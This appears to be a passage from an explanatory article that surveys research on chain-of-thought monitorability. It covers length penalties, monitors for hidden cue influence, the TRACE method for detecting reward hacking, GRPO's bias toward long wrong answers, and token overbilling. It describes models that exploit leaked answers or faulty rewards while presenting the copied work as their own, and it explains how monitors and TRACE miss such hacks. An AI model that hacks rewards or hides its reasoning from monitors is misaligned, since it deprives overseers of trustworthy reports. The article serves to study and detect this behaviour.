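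The correction makes the test more lenient. Flagging at random would score about 0.33 in this example, because flagging half of the B answers counts as two thirds of the required 75%. The monitor also gets full credit for flagging any 60 of the 80 answers, whether or not the hint caused those 60.

Noise is another problem. OpenAI ran each prompt 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, so an intervention with no real effect could easily seem to have one. The original paper kept every question on which the intervention seemed to work. Guan and colleagues later used 60% of the runs to decide which questions to keep and the rest to calculate the score. In one test, monitorability had appeared to fall late in training, but with the new method, too few questions showed a reliable effect to report a score for that period.

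### More text at higher effort

OpenAI found that models generally became easier to monitor as they reasoned for longer. Monitors that read the reasoning trace did far better than those that saw only the model's actions and final output.

OpenAI also trained a family of models of different sizes and ran each at many levels of effort. A small model at high effort could nearly match the ability of a large one at low effort, and its traces were easier to monitor. Choosing the small model means using more computation or accepting slightly lower ability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The company trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

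This result is compatible with Anthropic's because the two companies made different comparisons. In a hypothetical example, a hint changes 100 answers at each of two effort settings.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that acknowledge the hint | 30, averaging 500 tokens | 60, averaging 4,000 tokens |
| Traces that don't | 70, averaging 800 tokens | 40, averaging 5,000 tokens |

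At either setting, the traces that don't acknowledge the hint are longer on average, as Anthropic found. But raising the effort doubles the share that do acknowledge it, as OpenAI's result would suggest. Across both settings together, the traces that acknowledge the hint are therefore the longer ones, averaging about 2,800 tokens against 2,300. As with accuracy, the higher setting is the better choice, even though an unusually long trace at a known setting is a slight warning sign.

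The companies also measured different things. A faithfulness rate is calculated only from answers that the hint changed, whereas OpenAI's score also falls when the monitor raises false alarms. OpenAI's process tests include ordinary mathematics and physics, where a longer trace may just contain more of the steps the monitor checks for.

Higher effort doesn't help every model. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models clues about a user's opinions and then asked for the model's view on a related question. For example, a model might learn that the user is politically conservative before it advises on a county's vote about resettling refugees. The researchers measured how often an answer followed the user's preference without the trace recording a decision to adapt to it,

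U = F × (1 − V),

where F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those whose trace records the decision. If 60% of answers follow the preference and 70% of those admit it, U is 18%. A model can lower U either by admitting more or by adapting its answers less.

For both sizes of gpt-oss, U fell steadily from low to high effort. Between medium and high, the larger one improved by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on how it received the clue. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change between its high and max settings, and Gema and colleagues could rule out an improvement of more than 3.4 points. Inkling improved clearly in only one of four conditions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling both had room to improve, but they were tested near the top of their effort ranges, so the results don't show what happens when a model goes from very little reasoning to a moderate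 amount.

In preliminary tests, OpenAI also asked the model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor the additional reasoning. This improved monitorability, especially when the model had originally answered at low effort. Showing the monitor only the model's replies to these questions helped less, because they revealed less than the reasoning did.

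### Rewards for writing less

Developers have a commercial reason to train models to use fewer tokens, and OpenAI says that limiting the length of reasoning could make models harder to monitor. Without such a limit, training may do little harm to monitorability. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little.

Length penalties differ in which answers they make costly. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used the reward

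r = c · [1 − α · σ((n − m)/s)],

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the response's length, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the lengths of right answers to the same question. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 0.4, a right answer of average length earns 0.80. One that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.71.

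Comparing the length of each response with others to the same question avoids penalizing a model for writing more on hard problems. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 trained with a penalty weight (α) of 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on school arithmetic than the same model trained without a penalty, but only 22% fewer on AIME 2024. A weaker penalty shortened its responses to MATH problems from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

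Wrong answers get no reward at any length, so extra tokens lower the reward only for right answers. Spence's condition requires the opposite, that extra tokens lower the reward more for wrong answers than for right ones.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three other rewards.

| Method | Reward | Effect on length |
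|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | c, judged after cutting the response at L tokens | Only responses over the limit can lose reward |
| L1 | c − α · \|b − n\| | The model loses reward for missing a target of b tokens in either direction |
| Group length penalty | c + β · ℓ | The model gains or loses reward according to how long the other responses to the same question are |

L1 states the target in the prompt, so a user can change it later. In the group penalty, ℓ for a right answer is

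λ = 0.5 − (n − n_min)/(n_max − n_min),

where n_min and n_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. For a wrong answer, ℓ is λ or 0, whichever is lower. If the responses range from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, a right answer of 2,000 tokens gets a λ of 0.25, which β then scales into a bonus. A wrong answer of that length gets no bonus, so the model can't profit from giving up quickly. At 4,000 tokens, right and wrong answers lose the same amount.

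The researchers used these rewards to train two Qwen3 models and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which brought the total to five settings for each model and 15 in all.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Lewis-Lim and colleagues judged faithfulness by whether a trace helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, the model reads a description of a patient and predicts whether she has diabetes. Other language models, acting as predictors, see that answer and then guess what the model will say about another patient who differs in one respect. They make one guess after reading the trace and one without it. The faithfulness score is

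(a_trace − a_none)/(1 − a_none),

where a_trace and a_none are the predictors' accuracy with and without the trace. The original Qwen3-8B's traces raised accuracy from 68.3% to 77.8%. This was 9.5 points out of a possible 31.7, so the score was about 30%.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.7% | 29.8% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.0% | 29.6% | 38.5% |
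| Group length penalty | 23.0% | 33.1% | 29.7% |
| L1, target 512 tokens | 24.6% | 30.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, target 1,000 tokens | 24.3% | 26.4% | 21.3% |
| L1, target 3,000 tokens | 26.4% | 25.3% | 20.3% |

Scores fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. However, the group penalty made Qwen3-8B's traces 65% shorter and slightly more useful to the predictors.

Faithfulness declined mainly because the trained models had become less consistent. If a model answers "yes" to the same question in six runs out of ten, nobody can predict its answer more than 60% of the time, however good the trace. The researchers asked each question ten times and calculated the best score any predictor could achieve. The fall in this maximum accounted for more than half of the lost faithfulness in 8 of the 11 settings. Across all 15, changes in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency and only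 0.46 with changes in length.

The original Olmo3-7B, for instance, based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on glucose. It answered "yes" for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99% of the others, and its traces cited glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, with a 1,000-token target, it answered "yes" in 91% of runs for patients in the diabetic range, but also in about a quarter of runs for patients with normal glucose. Its traces still presented glucose as the main risk factor. Its faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

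It is debatable whether such traces are less faithful in the ordinary sense. Each might accurately describe what led to its own answer, while another run on the same patient takes a different path. The score would still fall, because it measures whether the trace is a guide to the model's general behaviour. General behaviour matters more to a hospital that wants to know how the model will treat the next patient than to someone investigating a single decision.

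Some of the loss did come from the traces themselves. When editing the patient's description changed the model's answer, even the original models' traces worsened predictions by 2 to 3 points. In one case, Olmo3-7B answered "no" for a woman with a low genetic risk of diabetes and "yes" for an otherwise identical woman with a medium risk. In its trace for the first woman, the model had set genetic risk aside and stressed glucose, so all three predictions for the second were "no". Training for shorter traces worsened predictions by a further 3 to 8 points on cases where the answer changed, in 10 of the 15 settings.

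### Detecting a user's opinions and a doctor's colleagues

Monitorability declined less. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used Gema and colleagues' test, in which a model learns a user's opinions, and scored a monitor that read only the traces. The monitor's score for each trained model was at most 0.08 below its score for the original version, although some traces were up to 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces began by summarising the user's profile and connected the answer to the user's views.

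The other test used medical exam questions with an added sentence favouring a wrong option, such as a claim that most of the doctor's colleagues believed it was correct. Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models, but L1 with a target of 512 tokens lowered them by more than 0.2 on all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

The influence was harder to detect in the shortened traces for two reasons. For Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the trace made no use of the added sentence in 40% of responses that chose the suggested option, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the sentence but presented it as support for a conclusion reached on medical grounds, which happened in 37% of such responses, up from 11%. Under the monitor's instructions, these cases counted as undetected. A careful reader could still have noticed the colleagues' opinion in the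 trace, so the lower score partly reflects a strict definition of detection.

A monitorability score also doesn't measure how strongly a cue affects the model. Before training with the group penalty, a claim about what doctors most often diagnose raised Olmo3-7B's chance of giving the suggested answer by 25 percentage points. After training, it raised that chance by 39 points. A model can therefore remain fairly easy to monitor while becoming less reliable.

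### Compression, training method and kind of cue

Earlier work on length penalties also produced mixed results. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, but the models in that study learned to earn more reward by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a simple word counter would probably have missed most of the text. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would make models harder to monitor, and confirmed this on artificial tasks with a penalty for traces above a fixed length.

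The amount of compression is the most obvious explanation for such differences. In the medical test, the fall in monitorability correlated at 0.68 with how much the traces had shortened relative to the original model's. Absolute length was a poor guide. Olmo3-7B with a 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B after ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

But compression can't explain every drop in faithfulness. On a test of general knowledge, L1 with a 3,000-token target only shortened Qwen3-8B's traces from 1,595 tokens to 1,438, yet faithfulness fell by 4.6 points. With a 512-token target, L1 cut the traces to 235 tokens, and faithfulness didn't fall.

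The training method probably matters because some methods damage the model. L1 with a 512-token target lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from between 89% and 92% to 68% or 69% in all three models, while the group penalty kept it at 90% or above. The group penalty also cut Olmo3-7B's traces on the general knowledge test to 590 tokens, compared with 783 for L1 with the 512-token target. It did so without the large loss of monitorability that L1 caused in the medical test. This evidence is only suggestive because the lengths and monitorability scores come from different tests, but it fits the idea that a model forced to abandon its usual way of solving problems also becomes less consistent and harder to follow.

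A method's effect on faithfulness also depends on the model. The same group penalty raised faithfulness by 3.3 points in Qwen3-8B and lowered it by more than 9 points in Qwen3-4B.

The kind of cue also makes a large difference. A model can acknowledge a user's opinions in one sentence, so a length penalty puts little pressure on it to drop that sentence. When a claim about colleagues' opinions and a medical argument both support the same answer, a model that has to be brief can give the argument alone. If a monitor needs to see several intermediate steps, for example to check how a model solved a problem, shortening the trace could remove them. These differences may explain why artificial tasks and tests of flattery give different results, but no study has compared them using the same model and penalty.

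Where a cue appears can affect whether a model discloses its influence, even if the wording stays the same. Gema and colleagues put identical text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's files. All 15 models recorded the decision to follow the user's preference less often when it came from the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it outright. The researchers also measured how often models followed a preference without acknowledging it. On that measure, instructing the models to name the source of everything they used narrowed the gap between the user's message and the tool in seven models and widened it in four.

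Lewis-Lim and colleagues also gave their monitor an advantage it wouldn't have in practice by quoting the planted cue in its instructions and asking whether the model had acted on it. Gema and colleagues tested a monitor that was told only to look for answers adapted to a user's preference. With the full trace, it scored responses that had followed the cue higher than responses that hadn't 71% to 73% of the time across the largest models from eight families. Guessing would give 50%. Adding the trace to the conversation and answer improved the result by only 1 to 2 percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and made no clear difference when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained 2 to 3 points from the trace in every condition but was less accurate overall.

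## Detecting shortcuts by how early the answer is fixed

A monitor that reads a model's trace can miss the model's use of a leaked answer if the trace never mentions it. Researchers can instead cut the trace short and make the model answer. If the model gives the same answer after a tenth of the trace as it does after the full trace, it didn't need the rest to find that answer.

### Early answering

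Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) called this test early answering in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer after each sentence of its traces, which averaged four sentences. The full trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model needed its trace least on questions that were easy for it. With no trace, it got 96% of the easiest science questions right, compared with 28% of the algebra problems.

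Lanham and colleagues call text written after the conclusion is fixed "post-hoc reasoning" and point out that it isn't necessarily unfaithful. Someone who sees at once that 51 is divisible by 3 can still explain correctly why it is.

### How TRACE works

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, adapted early answering to detect reward hacking in individual answers. They assume that a model exploits a flaw when doing so is easier than solving the task, so a model that is hacking should be able to get its reward after less reasoning. They call the method TRACE, short for Truncated Reasoning AUC (area under the curve) Evaluation.

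The software cuts a finished trace at several points. After each cut it adds the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so the model has to answer immediately. On mathematics problems the model gives five answers at each cut, and the software calculates the share that would earn the reward. On coding problems it writes one program at each cut, and the reward is normally the share of tests that the program passes. If R(x) is the average reward when the model has a fraction x of its trace, the TRACE score is

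A = ∫₀¹ R(x) dx.

A high score means that the model needed little of its trace to earn the reward.

Suppose two traces are each 2,000 tokens long and end in the right answer, but one model worked the answer out and the other took it from a leak in the prompt.

| Share of the trace kept | Reward, honest trace | Reward, leaked answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
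| 75% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Straight lines between the points divide the area under each curve into four strips, each 0.25 wide. The honest trace scores 0.25 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.8) = 0.325, and the other trace scores 0.25 × (0.8 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.95. Counting tokens would not distinguish the two traces.

Wang and colleagues set the threshold for suspicious scores at the model's average score before reinforcement learning, when they assume it hasn't yet learned to hack. If that average were 0.40 in this example, TRACE would flag the second trace and pass the first.

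### Planted flaws

Wang and colleagues planted two kinds of flaw in mathematics and coding tasks.

| | Leaked answer | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The right answer stands before the question, disguised as a problem number | Any negative number earns the reward |
| Coding | The prompt includes a correct program, and tells the model not to use it or to admit cheating if it does | Any program containing the word "else" earns the reward |

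They used reinforcement learning to train models on the flawed tasks until each earned more reward than the same model trained without the flaw. The models included versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

The resulting traces often looked like ordinary work. In one problem about arranging seven books on a shelf, a model with the leaked answer, 48, multiplied 2! × 2! × 3! × 4, which is 96, but wrote 48. On the same problem, a model trained with the faulty reward reached 115,200 in its reasoning and then submitted −115,200.

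The faulty reward shows why TRACE measures the reward an early answer earns instead of checking whether it matches the final answer. A model that has learned to give negative numbers may give a different one each time its reasoning is cut short, and all of them earn the reward even if none matches its final answer.

The researchers labeled the answers by removing the benefit of the flaw. For leaks, they replaced the right answer in the prompt with a wrong one, and counted an answer as hacked if the model was right with the correct leak and wrong with the false one. For faulty rewards, they checked the answer with a sound version of the reward. The leak test shows that the answer depended on the leak, but the model might still have solved the problem without a leak.

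### Detection scores

Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with a larger model acting as a monitor. They scored both by

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of flagged answers that were really hacked and R is the share of hacked answers that the detector flagged. In one experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on tasks with leaks, then tested it on prompts with and without them. In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, while the monitor levelled off at about 0.7, mostly by noticing errors in the logic. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1, because the model explained the copied programs as if it had designed them.

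The coding F1 of 0.6 is less impressive than the comparison suggests, because a detector that flags every answer might do as well. Such a detector has an F1 of 2h/(1 + h), where h is the share of answers that are hacked, so it scores 0.67 if half are hacked. Flagging every answer could explain the mathematics result only if nearly all the answers were hacked.

Trace length did not reveal the hacking. During training, average length changed in similar ways for models trained with and without the flaw, but the TRACE score rose sharply only for the model that had learned to hack.

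TRACE also worked when only some of the training data was flawed. With leaks in about a quarter of the mathematics problems, its F1 score soon rose above 0.8. The researchers then sorted the answers into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished the groups. The model found the leaked problem numbers, but not when the researchers grouped the answers by the monitor's verdicts instead.

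The leak is still in the prompt when the model has to answer early, so a high score might show only that the answer was available, not that the model had relied on it. Wang and colleagues' control models make this less likely in their experiments. Given the same prompts, a model trained without leaks usually earned the reward only after its trace had reached the answer, so it wasn't reading off the disguised number.

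The objection is more serious for a later version of the test. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for a reward by measuring how early a model gives its own final answer. They ran a small Qwen2.5 model on 50 school arithmetic problems, with and without the line "Hint: the answer is" followed by the right number. The model typically settled on its final answer after 3% of the trace with the hint and 73% without it. In a random pair of one hinted and one unhinted trace, the hinted one settled earlier about 88% of the time, counting ties as half. But the hint was explicit and stayed in the prompt, so any model that could read it could give the answer immediately. Shen and colleagues call early commitment grounds for suspicion, not proof of hacking.

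### Text after the answer is settled

Models also settle on an answer early when nobody has leaked it to them. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b answer at successive points in their reasoning traces. They also used a language model to read each partial trace and identify the answer, if any, reached so far.

On MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mostly require recall, forced answers were accurate from the start, while the reader often couldn't identify the answer until much later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, forced answers started near chance and improved along with the reader's guesses. For DeepSeek-R1, the two methods' rates of improvement differed by 0.505 on MMLU-Redux and only 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.334 and 0.185. On a question about the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 went through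 all four options three times, but its confidence, which the researchers measured from inside the model, didn't change.

Boppana and colleagues also conclude that backtracking and sudden realisations appear almost exclusively when the model is genuinely uncertain. Their figures support a weaker claim, that these events are less than half as common when the model is confident. They made up 4.5% of steps in most of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces and 2.0% in traces where its confidence never fell below 90%.

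Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer in a single sentence. They cut reasoning traces after every sentence and measured the model's confidence in its answer. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the largest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They call the sentence that produces this increase the commitment boundary. It usually came after 43% to 68% of the tokens in gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the benchmark, but after 13% to 23% in a Gemma 4 model's traces.

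To see whether the later text mattered, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics problems.

| Numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is biased toward their conclusion. When they changed the later text, the model could still read the original derivation before it. It had no intact working to use when they changed the earlier text, because they also removed everything after the boundary. Even so, changing half the later numbers altered more than a quarter of the answers, so text can evidently influence a model's answer even when the model didn't need that text to reach it.

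Measurements of models' internal states show the same tendency. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 58% of the mismatches between a model's internal state and its reasoning trace came from text that continued after the answer had stopped changing.

Making traces shorter doesn't necessarily remove this text. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) trained a small model on programming problems with a length penalty. Its traces became 8% shorter, but the share dominated by text after the answer rose from 27% to 37%, according to a classifier trained on forced answers. The confidence intervals overlap, so the rise could be chance. When the researchers withheld the reward from traces that the classifier flagged, the share fell to 8%. A separate language model that never saw the classifier's scores also rated more of these traces faithful, 73% compared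 with 49%. The final model solved 18.3% of the problems, compared with 21.4% for one trained without the filter, a difference of about four problems.

Parekh and Goyal separate three questions: whether a model keeps writing after its answer is available, whether its steps support the answer, and whether those steps caused the answer. A valid proof followed by a page of repetition does badly only on the first. TRACE measures something close to the first, and this measurement is used to infer that the visible steps may not have produced the answer.

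### False alarms

Easy questions are the most obvious source of false alarms. DeepSeek-R1's confidence in its final answer was at least 90% throughout 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces (41%). If 20 of 1,000 answers were hacked, a detector that flagged every trace like these would flag about 400 of the 980 honest answers. Even if it also caught all 20 hacks, fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct.

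Using the untrained model's average as the threshold helps account for differences between models. If the reward jumps from 0 to 1 after a fraction b of the trace, the TRACE score is 1 − b. By that formula, honest traces from the Gemma model would score about 0.77 to 0.87, and those from gpt-oss-20b about 0.32 to 0.57. A fixed threshold of 0.7 would therefore flag most of Gemma's honest traces. But a model's average covers both easy and hard questions, and a trace for an easy question can still score far above it.

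Training can also raise TRACE scores without any hacking. If the honest trace in the worked example had another 2,000 tokens of repetition after the answer, its score would rise from 0.325 to 0.66, above the threshold of 0.40. Such padding indicates more effort by token count but less by TRACE. Wang and colleagues suggest correcting for this by measuring how much the score rises on questions that contain no flaw.

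In this test, memorised questions look much like questions whose answers are leaked in the prompt. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) uses early answers to identify benchmark questions that a model saw in training. As the researchers removed more of the trace, accuracy fell much less on memorised questions than on new ones. A high TRACE score can't show whether the answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory, although a developer may want to know about both.

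A model that gives the right answer without a written trace may have reasoned internally rather than memorised the answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) distinguishes the two by editing the question. If the numbers change, a model that has memorised the answer will tend to repeat the old one, while a model that is reasoning should give a new one. If the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, only the model that relies on memory should have trouble.

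The instruction to answer may affect the result. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) warns that a model asked for only an answer may handle the question differently. Scalena and colleagues add that the instruction may make the model commit to an answer it would otherwise have kept reconsidering.

### Shortcuts that take work

TRACE can also miss hacks, because some shortcuts require a lot of reasoning. Other experiments support its premise that models prefer easy shortcuts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) placed the solution to a word puzzle in a file on a computer. Models cheated less often as the file became harder to find, and two of the five always cheated when it was in plain view and never otherwise. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) instead made the honest task harder, which raised the rate of cheating in every model, though only from 0% to 1.2% for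 Claude Opus 4.5.

But a shortcut can be easier than the intended task and still require a long trace. A model that spends most of its trace finding and decrypting a solution file would earn its reward late and could get a low TRACE score. Wang and colleagues disguised their leaked answers as small calculations, such as writing 12 as 3 × 3 + 3. Models took longer to learn this hack but eventually earned nearly the full reward. A monitor could detect the hack more easily because the model had to write out the calculation. Reading the trace may therefore catch some of the shortcuts that TRACE misses. It won't catch all of them, since 28% of the exploits in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* came with no explicit rationale.

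For complicated shortcuts, Wang and colleagues suggest telling the model to finish its reasoning quickly instead of demanding an immediate answer. A model that can finish in a few lines probably had little reasoning left to do.

### Later comparisons and costs

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested TRACE against a new method called GRIFT. It shares an author with the TRACE paper. GRIFT calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make a given trace more likely, sorts traces into two groups by these changes, and has a language model inspect 16 examples from each group to decide which group shows reward hacking. TRACE had an F1 of about 60% on both coding and logic questions, compared with about 80% for GRIFT.

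In a later evaluation on mathematics, TRACE reached at most 53% early in training, far below the nearly 1.0 it scored in the original evaluation. The original evaluation began only once the hacking model was earning more reward than the honest one. The later evaluation included the period when hacking was just emerging, when a warning would be most useful to a developer.

The researchers also used both methods to filter training data. They took a model that had partly learned to hack, collected its rewarded answers, and trained it further on the ones that looked honest. The table shows how often the resulting models answered correctly without relying on the leak.

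| Answers used for further training | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Chosen at random | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Chosen with TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Chosen with GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |

TRACE helped in mathematics but did no better than random selection in coding. Wang, Joshi and colleagues warn against penalizing high TRACE scores directly during training. They expect a model would learn to hack in a way that shows only when it has its full trace, though they didn't test this.

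All of these hacking experiments used small models, and the monitors that read the mathematics traces were much larger. Boppana and colleagues found that larger models can give their final answer earlier on recall questions, so false alarms could be more common with the largest models.

The test also takes a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues took five answers after every 30 tokens, so a trace of only 600 tokens would need about 100 extra answers. Each answer is short, but the model must first process the question and the partial trace. Scalena and colleagues consider repeatedly cutting the trace too computationally demanding for routine use, and instead train a small classifier on the model's internal activations to estimate when the answer has settled.

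TRACE also needs the reward function, which a developer has during training but a customer usually lacks. Shen and colleagues' version works without it, but still needs the full trace and a way to make the model continue from part of it. Customers of closed models therefore can't run either test.

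## How reasoning effort can be inflated

Customers who can't see a model's reasoning trace may judge an answer by its reported length, its price or the accompanying explanation. All of these can grow while the reasoning stays the same. Training can make wrong answers longer, a provider can overstate or pad what it bills for, and a plausible explanation can make a wrong answer easier to accept. A model could also shape its trace to suit a reader, but so far models have limited ability to do this when asked.

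### Longer wrong answers from training

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and the tokens in below-average answers less likely. The comparison gives each answer an "advantage",

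Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean)/std,

where Rᵢ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage but then averages over the answer's length. Apart from a limit on the size of each update, the push on each token is therefore

wᵢ = Aᵢ/|oᵢ|,

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the answer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this division treats long and short answers differently. Here is a made-up group of four answers to one question, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

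| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | +1 | +0.0020 |
| Right | 2,000 | +1 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong | 500 | −1 | −0.0020 |
| Wrong | 2,000 | −1 | −0.0005 |

Training discourages the long wrong answer only a quarter as strongly as the short wrong one, and it encourages the long right answer only a quarter as strongly as the short right one. Over many questions, wrong answers should become longer and right ones shorter. This is the reverse of Spence's condition, because extra tokens reduce both the penalty for a wrong answer and the reward for a right one.

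Liu and colleagues propose a correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which drops the divisions by length and by standard deviation. In the example, every token would then get a push of +0.5 or −0.5 divided by a constant, such as the maximum length allowed. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses got longer as the reward rose under both, but under GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. On five benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers, with no loss of accuracy.

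Many researchers took the growth in R1-Zero's responses during training as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues argue that the formula may have produced some of that growth. It probably didn't produce all of it, since responses also grew under the corrected version. They also found that R1-Zero's base model already wrote "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its responses that contained reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

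The same problem appears in implementations of PPO, an older algorithm. PPO's published formula doesn't divide by length, but all five of the open-source versions that Liu and colleagues checked do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the idea that penalties on wrong answers lengthen a model's output, since a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than one trained only on right answers. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that the bias lengthens responses mainly on hard questions, where most attempts fail. But according to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), right and wrong answers roughly balance in GRPO, so the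 overall effect is modest, though it is larger in a variant called GSPO. Even if average length changes little, right answers could be getting shorter while wrong ones get longer.

Another correction, DAPO, gives equal weight to every token in the group of answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, includes both DAPO and Dr. GRPO among its fixes. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes both as only partial fixes for the tendency to write too much.

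### Rewards for length

Some developers put length into the reward on purpose, as in *To Think or Not to Think*, where the longer traces became repetitive.

Even a tiny bonus for length can have a large effect in GRPO. *EFRame* (2025) explains that when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, correctness no longer distinguishes them, and any other term in the reward determines the update. Suppose four wrong answers have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the reward includes a bonus of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. Their rewards are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the longest answer has an advantage of about +1.34, which is more than the right answers received in the table above. A bonus ten times smaller would give the same advantage, because the standard deviation would also be ten times smaller. Under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by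 the standard deviation, the longest answer's advantage would be only +0.015. Conversely, a length penalty can reward a wrong answer for being the shortest in its group.

Reasoning effort can be inflated without anyone intending it. The developer pays for longer training runs, and customers pay for longer responses, so a company that both trains the model and charges by the token may recover its costs and more. Removing the biased average takes a few lines of code, but this only stops training from favouring long wrong answers and doesn't make length a sign of quality.

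### Inconsistent token counts

Once a model is in use, the provider counts the hidden tokens and bills for them. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared models' token use in mid-2025 and found many of the reported reasoning counts unreliable. For Anthropic's models, the reported count was the length of the rewritten trace that the customer saw, not the length of the original. For other models, the reasoning count was occasionally higher than the total for the whole response, which is impossible.

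Nous Research therefore estimated the number of hidden reasoning tokens by converting the visible answer to tokens, at about 3.1 characters per token, and subtracting the result from the total. For a 3,000-token response with a 620-character answer, the answer accounts for about 200 tokens and the hidden reasoning for about 2,800. This estimate depends on the total, which the provider also reports.

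Anyone who used the reported reasoning count as an effort proxy in 2025 would sometimes have been comparing the length of summaries with the length of full traces. Some of the errors may have arisen at OpenRouter, the intermediary through which Nous Research reached most of the models. The errors don't show that anyone paid too much, because customers usually pay for the total, and one of the errors made the reasoning look shorter than it was.

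### The incentive to overcount

Even when customers can see all the text, they can't be sure how many tokens it took. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus", which a model might produce as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

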